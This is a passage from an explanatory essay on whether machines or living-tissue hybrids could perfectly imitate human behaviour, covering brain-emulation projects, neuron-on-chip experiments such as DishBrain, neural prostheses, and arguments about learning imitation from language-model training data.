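- Use the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide.

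A simple calculation from the brain's mechanisms shows why the estimates vary so much. A human brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average. If modelling one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 per cent.

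Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. On Carlsmith's view, one such chip may be enough, while 10^21 operations a second would take about a million. But he was estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, and a system could do that without being human-like.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The whole mouse brain would need roughly 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's newer chips, is fast enough but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory. If each human neuron needed as much as a mouse neuron, a human brain with 10^11 neurons would need up to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 3,000 terabytes, which is the memory of about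 10,000 of these chips.

That would be expensive, but large AI companies already use more chips than this. The estimate assumes fairly simple neurons, though, and would be much higher if a faithful copy had to include individual molecules.

### Copying the brains of worms, flies and mice

The most direct way to test whether a brain needs living tissue is to build one without it. Brain emulation tries to reproduce a particular brain's activity in a computer, using measurements of that brain's structure. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to match what the brain produces and not the internal causes that produce it. This is roughly the difference between process imitation and output imitation. The table below gives their figures for three animals.

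| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | A leading simulation | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | The nervous system, with about ten separate reconstructions | 136 neurons with a simulated body (2024) | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brains, and a male's entire central nervous system | More than 127,000 simplified neurons (2024) | Activity behind feeding and grooming, without a body |
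| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.2% of the brain | A patch of visual cortex with 231,000 neurons, 52,000 of them in detail (2020) | Neural responses to moving patterns, but no behaviour |

The fly simulation is impressive for such a simple model. Philip Shiu and his colleagues took the connections from the wiring map and tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, including some from tests that silenced or activated particular neurons in real flies. This figure comes from a report that Shiu co-wrote. But the tests mainly covered two well-studied circuits, and the simulated neurons were silent until something stimulated them, unlike those of a living fly.

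In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), events in the virtual world, such as contact with food or dust on the antennae, send currents into the matching sensory neurons every 15 milliseconds. A few neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body then control turning, forward speed and feeding, and the virtual fly walks, eats and cleans itself.

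This link is much narrower than the one in a real fly. The brain model supplies high-level signals such as "turn" or "stop", and another layer of software has to convert them into coordinated leg movements. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the project a work in progress.

Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed how easily such a demonstration can mislead. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until the worm network could control the body. Worms have no legs, so the training must have supplied much of the skill. A virtual fly that walks well is therefore weak evidence that its brain model works like a fly's brain, unless the builders can show that the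 original wiring matters. A better test is to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living fly and compare the effects, as Shiu's team did.

After the release of the male fly's wiring map, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it had learned a single music track and could not play others.

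A wiring map leaves out much of how the worm's nervous system works. Biologists published the first map in 1986, and 40 years later nobody has reproduced the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning, sleep and searching for food. An electron microscope map shows which neurons connect, but very little about how strongly one affects another or which chemicals they use. It often misses the direct electrical links between cells, and it can't show how connections change with experience. Worm neurons also communicate through more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act without a synapse, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that no worm simulation includes them. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring predicted.

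These are all missing measurements, and none is known to be impossible for a computer to represent. Researchers don't yet know which of them a faithful emulation needs. The measurements may still be very hard to get in larger animals. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail, and according to the report, this is likely to remain extremely difficult in mammals. The mapping also destroys the brain, so anyone comparing an emulated person with the original would need to have recorded the original's behaviour beforehand.

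These obstacles limit brain emulation, which is only one way to imitate people. Language models hold conversations without a map of anyone's brain, so a failure to emulate brains would not prevent machines from imitating human output by other methods.

### Simulating a mind and having one

Some philosophers think that even a perfect emulation would lack a mind. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. He receives Chinese symbols and follows the rules to choose which symbols to send out. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought understanding depended on causal powers that brains have and programs lack, and he pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

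In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, one of Seth's reasons is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things.

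Critics question whether only living things can be conscious. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* adds that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

Neither argument implies that a machine would behave differently from a person. Searle's assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it gives no reason to expect worse ones. The comparison with a storm doesn't show that behavior would differ either. In a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one commenter points out that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Conversation is like arithmetic in this respect, because a reply typed by a simulated person is still a reply. The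 two sides disagree about whether understanding and consciousness are also like arithmetic.

Neither argument sets a limit on imitation unless we add that some of the things people do require understanding or consciousness. Block's giant table is a problem for the strongest version of this claim, since it could pass any test of fixed length and few people would call it conscious. But nobody can build the table, so a sceptic could still claim that no unconscious machine of a practical size will ever match human behaviour. Judges could test that claim if the sceptic specified what such a machine would get wrong.

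## Could hybrids of living tissue and machine go further?

Suppose that living tissue does have some special ingredient that human behaviour requires and no machine can supply. Engineers could still use that ingredient by building with living tissue. Call this the argument from inclusion:

1. Machines cannot fully imitate people because they lack an ingredient that living tissue has.
2. A hybrid can contain living tissue, and therefore the ingredient.
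3. The lack of that ingredient therefore sets no limit on hybrids.

The argument holds if a small piece of tissue is enough to supply the ingredient. For example, if Penrose and Hameroff were right about microtubules, a hybrid with a few thousand neurons would have the ingredient, because every neuron has microtubules. But the ingredient might belong only to whole organisms. If it depends on regulating a body, neurons on a chip would lack it even though they are alive, because they have no body to regulate.

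Even where the argument holds, it only removes one reason to think that hybrids face a limit. It gives no reason to expect that any hybrid will do better than a machine. A mouse's brain is made of living neurons, but mice can't hold a conversation. Neither can a piece of human cortex that a surgeon has removed and a laboratory has kept alive, though it may once have helped someone to talk. Both lack the organisation that conversation requires. Language models have no living tissue, and they converse far better than any living tissue in a laboratory dish.

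### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Philosophers have imagined hybrids that have the right organisation from the start, because they begin as people. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagined a series of operations on his own brain. The first replaces a single neuron with a silicon chip that does exactly the same job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and its output back again. The second operation replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the artificial region needs converters only at its edge. The region grows until no neurons are left.

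Chalmers credits earlier versions of the idea to several philosophers, including Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it against Searle in 1980. Pylyshyn suggested that someone whose neurons were replaced by chips would go on talking just as before, though on Searle's view the words would gradually stop meaning anything. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar "brain prosthesis" and thought the person's conscious experience would not change.

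Chalmers wanted to show that the final robot would be conscious. If it weren't, the person's experience would either vanish all at once when a chip replaced one particular neuron, which seems bizarre, or fade gradually. If it faded, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have faint experiences but behave normally. At a basketball game, Joe would exclaim about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person with no malfunction could be so wrong about his own experience. He presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

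Chalmers assumes from the start that Joe's behaviour stays the same, so that behaviour is no evidence either way. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explicitly assumes, in its version of the thought experiment, that each replacement preserves the behaviour of the whole system. Neither version can therefore show that perfect imitation is possible.

Whether a chip could do everything a neuron does is a question for biologists and engineers. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) objects that Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky seem to consider only electrical signals and disregard other brain states. A chip might also have to release and detect neuropeptides, which are missing from simulations of the worm. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's position is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only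 neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness needs. If the same were true of the organisation behind human behaviour, people would start to behave differently at some point in the series, and that point would mark a limit for machines.

The series also shows that hybrids fall on a range between a machine with no living tissue and an ordinary person. A person with one artificial neuron is technically a hybrid and would pass any test of human likeness, so a limit for hybrids means little unless we specify how much of the person may remain.

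A useful claim about hybrids has to say where the organisation of the living tissue came from, as well as how much tissue there is. One per cent of a human brain is about 860 million neurons. If they came from an adult's brain with their connections intact, they might preserve some of what that person had learned, whereas the same number grown in a laboratory would never have learned anything.

### Neurons that play Pong

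Laboratory hybrids start near the other end of the range, with very little living tissue. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes early examples in which cultured neurons steered a simulated animal, controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft, and served as the "brains" of robots.

The best-known later system is DishBrain, from the Australian company Cortical Labs and its university partners. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes human or mouse neurons grown on a chip covered with electrodes that could stimulate the cells and record their activity. Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* gives the number of cells as 800,000.

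The team connected the chip to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and frequency represented the ball's position. Activity in one area of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of pulses. After a miss, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

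Because neurons in a dish have no built-in goal of winning at Pong, the researchers relied on the free energy principle, a theory that implies that networks of neurons change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable. If so, a culture should hit the ball more often over time, because it receives regular pulses after a hit and noise after a miss.

Over 399 sessions, the team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Both human and mouse cultures produced longer rallies in the later period. Three kinds of control did not: chips with no cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a program that moved the paddle at random. Human cultures started worse than most of the controls and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures. In a further 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Cultures that received information about the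 ball improved significantly only when they also received the regular pulses for hits and the unpredictable ones for misses.

These controls matter because even a material with no cells can seem to learn. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues mention an experiment in which a hydrogel, a soft, water-filled material, got better at Pong, so improvement at the game does not by itself show that anything brain-like is going on.

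The DishBrain paper caused an argument mainly because its title used the word "sentience", which Kagan and colleagues defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers challenged the claim that the neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior" in a letter titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a technical, deflationary sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

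"Sentient" was an unfortunate choice of word because most readers take it to mean able to feel. A thermostat that learns a household's habits might meet the paper's definition. Kagan himself told Scientific American that the neurons were far from being an actual brain and showed no signs of consciousness. So the two sides disagreed more about what to call the cells' behavior than about what the cells had done.

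### Balancing poles and finding food

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used brain organoids, three-dimensional clumps of tissue that they grew from mouse stem cells. Each was smaller than a peppercorn. The task was to keep a pole upright on a virtual cart, much like balancing a ruler on the palm of a hand. The strength of the stimulation represented the pole's angle, and the organoid's activity determined how hard to push the cart.

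The organoid received no training signal while it balanced the pole. After each attempt, software compared the average balancing time over the last five attempts with the average over the last twenty. If performance had not improved, the software stimulated some of the neurons, learning from experience which ones to choose. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports that organoids met the team's standard for success 46 per cent of the time with this training, and 4.5 per cent of the time when the software chose neurons at random.

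The software clearly contributed to the improvement, because it searched for the stimulation that helped. But the coaching stopped during each attempt, so the tissue must have changed in a way that improved its control of the pole. The change didn't last. After 15 minutes of practice and 45 minutes of rest, the organoids' performance was back where it had started.

Cortical Labs now sells a computer called the CL1, which keeps a culture of human neurons alive on a chip. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) describes it as the first commercial system from the researchers behind DishBrain. The company and the Honda Research Institute Europe used 26 cultures on these machines to study how to send information to neurons. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) gave the cultures control of a simulated agent that looked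 for food on a six-by-six grid. The cultures received one of three signals, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest in front of the agent, to its left, or in either of the other two directions (right or behind). The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right.

Over more than 4,000 hours, the team tried 1,296 ways of encoding the signal, varying features such as the strength and frequency of the pulses. They retested the best 64, and 12 produced consistent learning. With these 12, the cultures scored higher than a standard learning program that had the same amount of practice.

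That comparison tested learning quickly from very few moves, and programs of this kind usually need far more practice, so it is weak evidence of how good either could become. The task is also easy for a computer. A programmer could solve it with three rules: turn left if the smell is on the left, turn right if it is on the right or behind, and otherwise go forward. The hard part was getting the smell's direction into living tissue in a form it could use.

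The company has since connected neurons to a robot dog. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* that the neurons directed the dog towards a target on a simple map, but that the technology is not yet particularly fast or efficient.

### When the software does the learning

In some hybrids, the tissue doesn't have to learn. In a method called reservoir computing, engineers send in pulses that represent, for example, a recorded sound, and the tissue responds with a complicated pattern of activity. An ordinary computer program then learns which patterns go with which sounds. Brainoware, a 2023 system from Indiana University that used a human brain organoid, worked along these lines. Robbins and colleagues note that the method has had some success in classifying snippets of speech and predicting the behaviour of equations.

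Researchers at the University of Bristol used organoids to read Braille, with an accuracy of 83 per cent according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. But *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes the experiment as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of whether organoids learn, because the organoids received no feedback.

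Results like these make it hard to say how much the tissue contributes. One test would be to give the program the original pulses directly, bypassing the tissue, and see how much accuracy it loses. If it loses none, the electronic part could have done just as well alone.

The Pong, pole-balancing and grid experiments did not measure how closely a hybrid imitates people. The first two compared the tissue's performance with that of controls or under different kinds of training, and the grid experiment compared it with a computer program's. A culture of human neurons could become excellent at all three tasks without making human mistakes or using human strategies.

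### From a dish to a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 100,000 times as many as DishBrain. Cosmos reports that the DishBrain team compared the size of their culture to that of a bumblebee's brain.

In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners launched a larger installation in Singapore, a cluster of 20 CL1s. CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* (2026) gives it 16 million neurons in total, or 800,000 per machine. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 per machine, or 4 million in total. Even on the higher figure, the cluster has about one neuron for every 5,000 in a human brain.

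It would take 107,500 machines with 800,000 neurons each to match the number of neurons in a human brain. At $35,000 apiece, they would cost nearly $4 billion. They still wouldn't form a single brain, because each machine holds a separate culture. Neurons in different machines can't grow connections to one another, so signals between them would have to pass through electronics.

A single large piece of tissue is hard to supply with oxygen. In a living brain, blood vessels bring oxygen close to every cell. Most organoids have no working blood supply, so oxygen has to seep in from the surface, and cells at the centre die if the organoid grows too large. Spreading neurons in a thin layer keeps them all near the nutrient fluid but loses the brain's three-dimensional structure.

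The tissue also needs sensory input to learn from. Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, while DishBrain's neurons received the ball's position through eight electrodes. Zhou and colleagues consider it much harder to send meaningful information into a culture than to read its activity, because neurons are noisy and their responses change over time. More electrodes would help, but researchers would still have to work out what signals to send.

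Hybrids also need a training signal. In a living brain, chemicals such as dopamine help to strengthen the connections behind successful actions, and hunger, pain and other people's reactions all affect what someone learns. The mouse organoids had no dopamine system and no body, so software had to supply the training signal. Nobody yet knows what signal would teach neurons in a dish to make small talk. David Haussler, one of the Santa Cruz researchers, thinks long-term learning will probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions.

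Finally, the cells don't live long enough. Nexithon Technologies reports that a CL1 keeps its neurons alive for six months. A human baby of that age can't talk, despite having a complete brain, a body and constant company. National Geographic reports that the neurons in today's living computers are also immature, more like a fetus's than an adult's. A laboratory that wanted human-like conversation from such tissue might have to keep it alive for years and give it experiences like those of a growing child.

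These obstacles are all practical, and engineers may overcome some of them. But overcoming them all could mean growing something very close to a human brain. The living tissue would then account for nearly all of the imitation.

Tissue might still be useful if it does the same work more cheaply. CNews reports that renting a CL1's computing power costs about $2,200 a month, roughly half the price of a high-end AI chip from a large cloud company. The comparison means little without a measure of how much useful work each can do. Supporters also expect neurons to use far less energy, but according to Nexithon Technologies, the partners in Singapore have published no benchmark to support this.

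### Hybrids that begin as people

Neural prostheses are hybrids that start with a whole person and replace or bypass one function. The most familiar is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve directly when the cells that normally turn sound into nerve signals no longer work.

Speech prostheses help people who cannot talk because of paralysis. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the parts of the brain that control the mouth and throat, and the patient tries to speak. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds, and a language model helps work out the most likely words. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave a man with motor neurone disease a synthetic voice based on recordings from before his illness.

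That voice imitates one particular man, and he still decides what to say. The language model makes the division between man and machine less clear, because it may replace an unusual word he intended with a more common one. If it did this often, he would sound a little less like himself, even though his own brain was still producing the thoughts.

Memory prostheses are less developed. Researchers at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories. They modelled how activity in one part of the hippocampus leads to activity in the next, used the model to calculate what the second part should do, and stimulated it accordingly. Patients then remembered pictures better. Like Chalmers's chip, the device takes in the signals that a piece of tissue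 would receive and produces the output that the tissue should, but it works alongside the hippocampus rather than replacing it.

*Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* describes a proposal to combine both kinds of hybrid. Doctors would graft an organoid into a damaged brain. Electronics would monitor the graft and the surrounding tissue, and adjust the stimulation to help the two work together.

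Prostheses can test, one function at a time, the claim that living tissue is special. If a device took over a function completely and the patient's family noticed no difference, that function would not depend on anything that only living tissue has. Nobody has come close to doing this for language or personality, the functions that matter most in conversation.

Some engineers have added living tissue only to the outside of a machine. Researchers at the University of Tokyo covered a robotic finger with living skin grown from human cells, and later made a small robotic face that could smile. This imitates only a person's appearance, so it would make no difference in Turing's typed game, but a judge who met the robot in person would have one less clue that it was a machine.

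## Can imitation be learned from records of what people do?

Developers of language models collect a vast amount of text that people have written and train a neural network to predict each next piece of it, without copying or growing a brain. A predictor that always makes the likeliest guess loses the variety in what people do. Language models avoid this problem because their training does not reward them for the best single guess.

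### Why a perfect predictor would be a perfect imitator

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token the writer actually used. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the loss is zero if the model was certain of that token, 0.69 if q was a half, and 4.6 if q was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible.

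A model has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match people's. Suppose people answer a question "yes" 90 per cent of the time and "no" the rest. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent has an average loss of 0.325 nats. At 99 per cent, the average loss rises to 0.470, because the loss is 4.6 nats whenever the answer is "no". At 80 per cent, it is 0.362.

The same is true of any text. If people produce x with probability P(x) and the model gives it probability M(x), then:

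average loss = −Σ P(x) ln M(x) = H(P) + D(P‖M)

H(P) is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable people are even to someone who knows their exact probabilities. No model can reduce it. D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)) is the divergence between people and the model. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A model with zero divergence could write by repeatedly drawing a token at random with the probabilities it has learned and adding it to the text. It would then produce every possible text exactly as often as people do, as Block's table could, but without storing any conversations.

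A model trained on text imitates whoever wrote it, so a perfect model of the web would imitate people in proportion to how much they write there. People who rarely write would barely be represented. Developers then usually fine-tune the model to be a helpful assistant, which deliberately moves it away from the distribution of the recorded text.

### From training loss to what a judge could notice

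Real models have some divergence left. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much a judge could make of it:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

Suppose a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy. For a single token, the total variation distance is at most √0.005, or about 0.07, so the best possible judge is right at most 53.5 per cent of the time.

Over a longer text, the divergences of the tokens add up. For 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words, the total is 5 nats, and the inequality puts the distance at no more than 1.58. This guarantees nothing, because the distance can never exceed 1. The bound already reaches 1 at 200 tokens. To guarantee a distance of no more than about 0.07 over all 500 tokens, the model would need an excess of no more than 0.00002 nats per token.

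A judge can fail even when the guarantee doesn't hold. Suppose a model is perfect except that one human transcript in twenty contains something to which it assigns a probability of e^-100. The divergence is nearly 5 nats, but the distance is only 0.05, because the other 19 transcripts contain no evidence the judge can use. A small error in every reply is much easier to exploit. The machine that used a phrase in 60 per cent of its replies instead of 50 had an excess of only 0.02 nats per reply, yet the best judge could identify it almost every time after 500 replies.

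Developers also cannot measure the excess directly, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. A measured loss of 2 nats per token might include 0.01 nats of error or 0.2. Researchers estimate the entropy by fitting curves to the losses of models of different sizes, and the estimate depends on the curve they choose.

### A claimed proof that imitation cannot be learned

A perfect predictor of human behaviour would be a perfect imitator, but training one, or even coming close, may be impossible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that it would take astronomical resources for situations of realistic complexity.

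They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The authors also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so that some program that behaves like a person must exist. They call her task AI-by-Learning:

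- Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour b is also a string of binary digits.
- For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show, out of the set B of all possible behaviours.
- Dr Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

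The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. If people might give 10 of 1,000 possible replies, the fraction is 1 per cent. Her program only has to beat this by a small margin, ε(n), and she only has to find such a program with some small probability, δ(n). Neither ε(n) nor δ(n) may shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. This is a much lower standard than close imitation, since the program doesn't have to give each reply as often as people do.

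The proof compares her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single binary digit, the problem is to decide whether a short, efficient program can always work out y from x, or whether no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Telling them apart is hard because pairs that follow an undiscovered rule look very much like pairs that follow no rule. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to a huge range of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

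The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give her method the strings x as "situations" and the digits y as "behaviours".
3. Run the method several times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method will almost certainly have found one that clearly beats a coin toss. If none exists, no program it found can do so. The best program's score therefore reveals which case is true.
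5. Her method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since that problem is intractable, no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers build in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial part of it, such as language. Engineers can't avoid the problem by having systems learn the parts separately, because if the parts could be learned and combined efficiently, the whole could be learned efficiently too. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously enough.

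### Does the proof apply to people?

Michael Guerzhoy, whose classification of sceptical arguments includes this one, thinks the proof goes wrong at step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, even one unrelated to people. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on these other pairs, so the existence of such a method would not lead to a contradiction.

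Guerzhoy argues that if the proof worked for human behaviour, it would work just as well for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because every step stays the same when "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". Yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet's photographs more than a decade ago. He also gives the example of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below a fixed value. A computer can easily learn to do this for images of any size, but the same proof would imply that it can't. This second example addresses a possible objection that ImageNet's photographs have a limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as situations grow.

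The general mistake is to infer that one problem is hard because the class it belongs to is hard. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, a class of logic puzzles that is intractable in general, although puzzles in which every condition has at most two parts are easy. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, anyone predicting a chess player's next move can rule out illegal moves. This structure may or may not be enough to make people learnable, but the proof takes no account of it.

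A learning method can exploit such structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to images: they detected the same small features in every part of a picture. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who tried to repair the proof would probably have to show that no inductive bias is well suited to human behaviour. They would also need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. He does not claim that the proof's neglect of inductive bias is itself an error.

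The authors partly defend the theorem by saying that it covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this still includes many distributions that are nothing like human behaviour. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the result.

Van Rooij has stated the result with varying caution. The Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a talk in which she presented it as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which seems to leave room for a method with the right assumptions built in. In 2026 she and Olivia Guest restated the strong conclusion in a paper for psychologists. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes her as saying that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't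 even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. In her remarks there, she adds no argument that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, a step the proof requires.

The theorem does show that if NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, then no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, even slightly better than chance. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have long known that some easily computed patterns cannot be learned from examples. Still, the result is a useful warning against assuming that enough data and computing power must eventually produce a good imitation of anything. If machines can learn to imitate people, it is because human behaviour has the kind of structure that their learning methods are good at finding.

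Existing language models suggest that human conversation has at least some patterns that machines can learn. There are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 letters and spaces, and Block guessed that about 10^15 sentences of roughly that length make sense. A random string would therefore pass for a sensible reply about once in 10^128 attempts, whereas a language model writes one most of the time. It can do so after reading 500 characters of conversation, or about 2,400 binary digits. If the difficulty of learning to write even barely human-like replies doubled with each extra binary digit of conversation, nobody could have trained such a model.

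Van Rooij and colleagues claim that today's systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, but that is hard to believe for ordinary typed conversation. Their claim that rigorous tests reveal large differences between these systems and people is more plausible, and only experiments can settle it.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Guerzhoy, and too far, when it claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mostly concern fully general solutions. Online banking depends on codes that are hard to break in practice as well as in the worst case. But cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases, and nobody has shown that imitating human behaviour is such a problem.

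### What evolution and children show

Guerzhoy also argues against intractability on the grounds that evolution produced speakers, but he acknowledges that this does not rule out that speakers were exponentially unlikely to evolve. Only planets where speakers had evolved would have anyone to ask the question, so we would see a success on our own planet however rare such successes were.

A more direct problem with using evolution against van Rooij and colleagues is that evolution did not learn to imitate anybody. It had no records of human speech to match, because there were no speakers yet, and any creatures that survived would have counted as a success. Its success therefore doesn't show that a machine can learn from examples to behave like people.

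Children are a better comparison because they learn to talk much like the people around them within a few years, from far fewer words than a language model reads. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is computation. If it is, then at least one computational method, the one a child's brain uses, can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time.

But the child starts with a human brain. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children can learn language from so little data only because much of its structure is innate. In Guerzhoy's terms, evolution gave them an excellent inductive bias. Children also learn from more than records, since they can ask for a biscuit and see what happens. Their success shows that a suitable bias exists, but engineers still have to find one that works for a machine. If theirs is worse, they may need much more data.

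### What the records leave out

Even a perfect learner can only learn what the records contain. In 2020, Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages usually follow others, then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

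Bender and Koller used the story to support their claim about form and meaning. As an argument about imitation, it depends on the octopus having had little to learn from. The octopus has only followed two people's chat, perhaps never about bears, whereas web training data includes a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons. Guerzhoy says Bender and Koller also doubted that any model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals", and suggests that the success of GPT-3, released the same year, may have refuted them. Bender and Koller did allow that a model might learn meaning from text combined with pictures, or from computer code combined with its results.

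The octopus also has an easier task than the story suggests. To imitate the missing islander, it only has to write what he would have written, which might be "Oh no! Run!", whether or not that saves anyone from a bear.

Text also omits most of what goes on in a writer's head. Suppose Anna writes that she slept badly. She knows why, but her reader doesn't, and nothing she has written before reveals it. The reason can't be predicted from the text, so it counts as part of the text's entropy. A perfect imitator that had to explain why it slept badly would pick a reason at random, choosing each one as often as people in general give it. That is enough to pass for some plausible person. But if the imitator has to pass for Anna, and the judge is her sister, who knows that the baby was ill, it will probably be caught, and better training on the same text would not help.

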